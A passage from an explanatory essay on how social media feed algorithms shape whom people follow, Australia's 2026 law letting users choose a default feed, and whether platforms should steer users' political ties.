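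Both experiments measured attitudes after three months, but the feedback loop also depends on whom people follow. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched the algorithm off still followed almost the same accounts seven weeks later. A chronological feed shows posts from only those accounts, so any changes the algorithm made to the list still affect what people see. If follows ended at the rate found in the Korean data, half of the accounts on someone's list would be gone after about 16 months.

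Switching off recommended posts limits the feed to followed accounts, so the feed algorithm no longer introduces Ines to new ones. This weakens one part of the feedback loop but strengthens another, because what she reads then depends entirely on which accounts she has kept following.

### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia is about to try giving social media users a choice of default feed nationwide. Platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose between a feed that includes personalized recommendations and one with the friends and creators they follow, according to the September media release *My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026). Parliament passed the law on 25 November, Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*.

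Both options in the Australian plan might use an algorithm. The Nightly's *Social media laws* describes the second option as chronological, but the government's release doesn't mention the order of posts. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the plan doesn't specify the order and that the government is still consulting on the detailed rules. A platform might therefore be able to rank posts from followed accounts by how engaging they are.

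Most experts would have preferred to make the feed without an algorithm the default and let users opt in to recommendations, according to Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. In Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*, one academic argues that "a toggle most people will never find is not a real control". The notification should make the choice harder to miss than a setting buried in a menu, but defaults still seem to matter. Most participants in the X experiment had been using the default algorithmic feed, although Americans in general told YouGov they prefer chronological ones. Heavy users' different tastes may explain part of the gap.

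Established users who choose the following feed will keep the accounts they found through the algorithm, so their networks should change slowly at first. New users could be more affected because they don't follow anyone yet. But they'll need to find accounts somewhere, and the release covers only the default feed, not suggestions of whom to follow. If those suggestions stay as they are, new users with a following feed may depend on them more than other users do.

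The effect will be hard to measure by comparing people who choose different feeds, because those who opt out of recommendations probably already differed from the others, as the chronological users in the X experiment did. A platform could learn more by sending the notification to randomly chosen groups at different times and comparing whom they followed in the meantime.

### Should platforms steer political ties?

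A platform that suggests political opponents, or asks users to think twice before dropping them, is trying to influence whom people associate with. One can object that a company shouldn't do this, even if it works. The platform would also have to estimate each user's opinions, which many people would not want. Less division is also not always better. In the voter models, slow rewiring keeps the network together, but one opinion eventually takes over.

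Defenders of such measures can reply that recommenders influence political ties anyway. X's feed led people to follow more conservative accounts, whether or not anybody intended it, and Twitter's early suggestions favoured popular accounts. This is a good reason not to treat the current design as neutral, but it doesn't show that a company should pursue a political goal of its own. Deliberate influence is also harder to forgive than an accidental effect.

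Some remedies don't require the platform to profile users. A recommender can give less weight to shared contacts without knowing anyone's politics, and a snooze button works the same way for every account. But to warn users before they unfollow their last opposing source, the platform has to decide what counts as an opposing view.

Another approach is to let users choose between two feeds. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese defended the Australian plan by saying "it is about giving people control". The opposition Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* objects to "sweeping powers over lawful speech, news, political debate" and says the draft gives the communications minister too much power. The draft requires platforms to provide user tools as the minister directs, according to the law firm Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care*. The objection is directed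 at the government as a whole rather than at platforms, and a choice between two feeds gives a minister little say over which opinions anyone sees.

Letting users choose their feed can fail to weaken the feedback loop, because people who have already unfollowed everyone they disagree with can choose to see only the accounts they kept.
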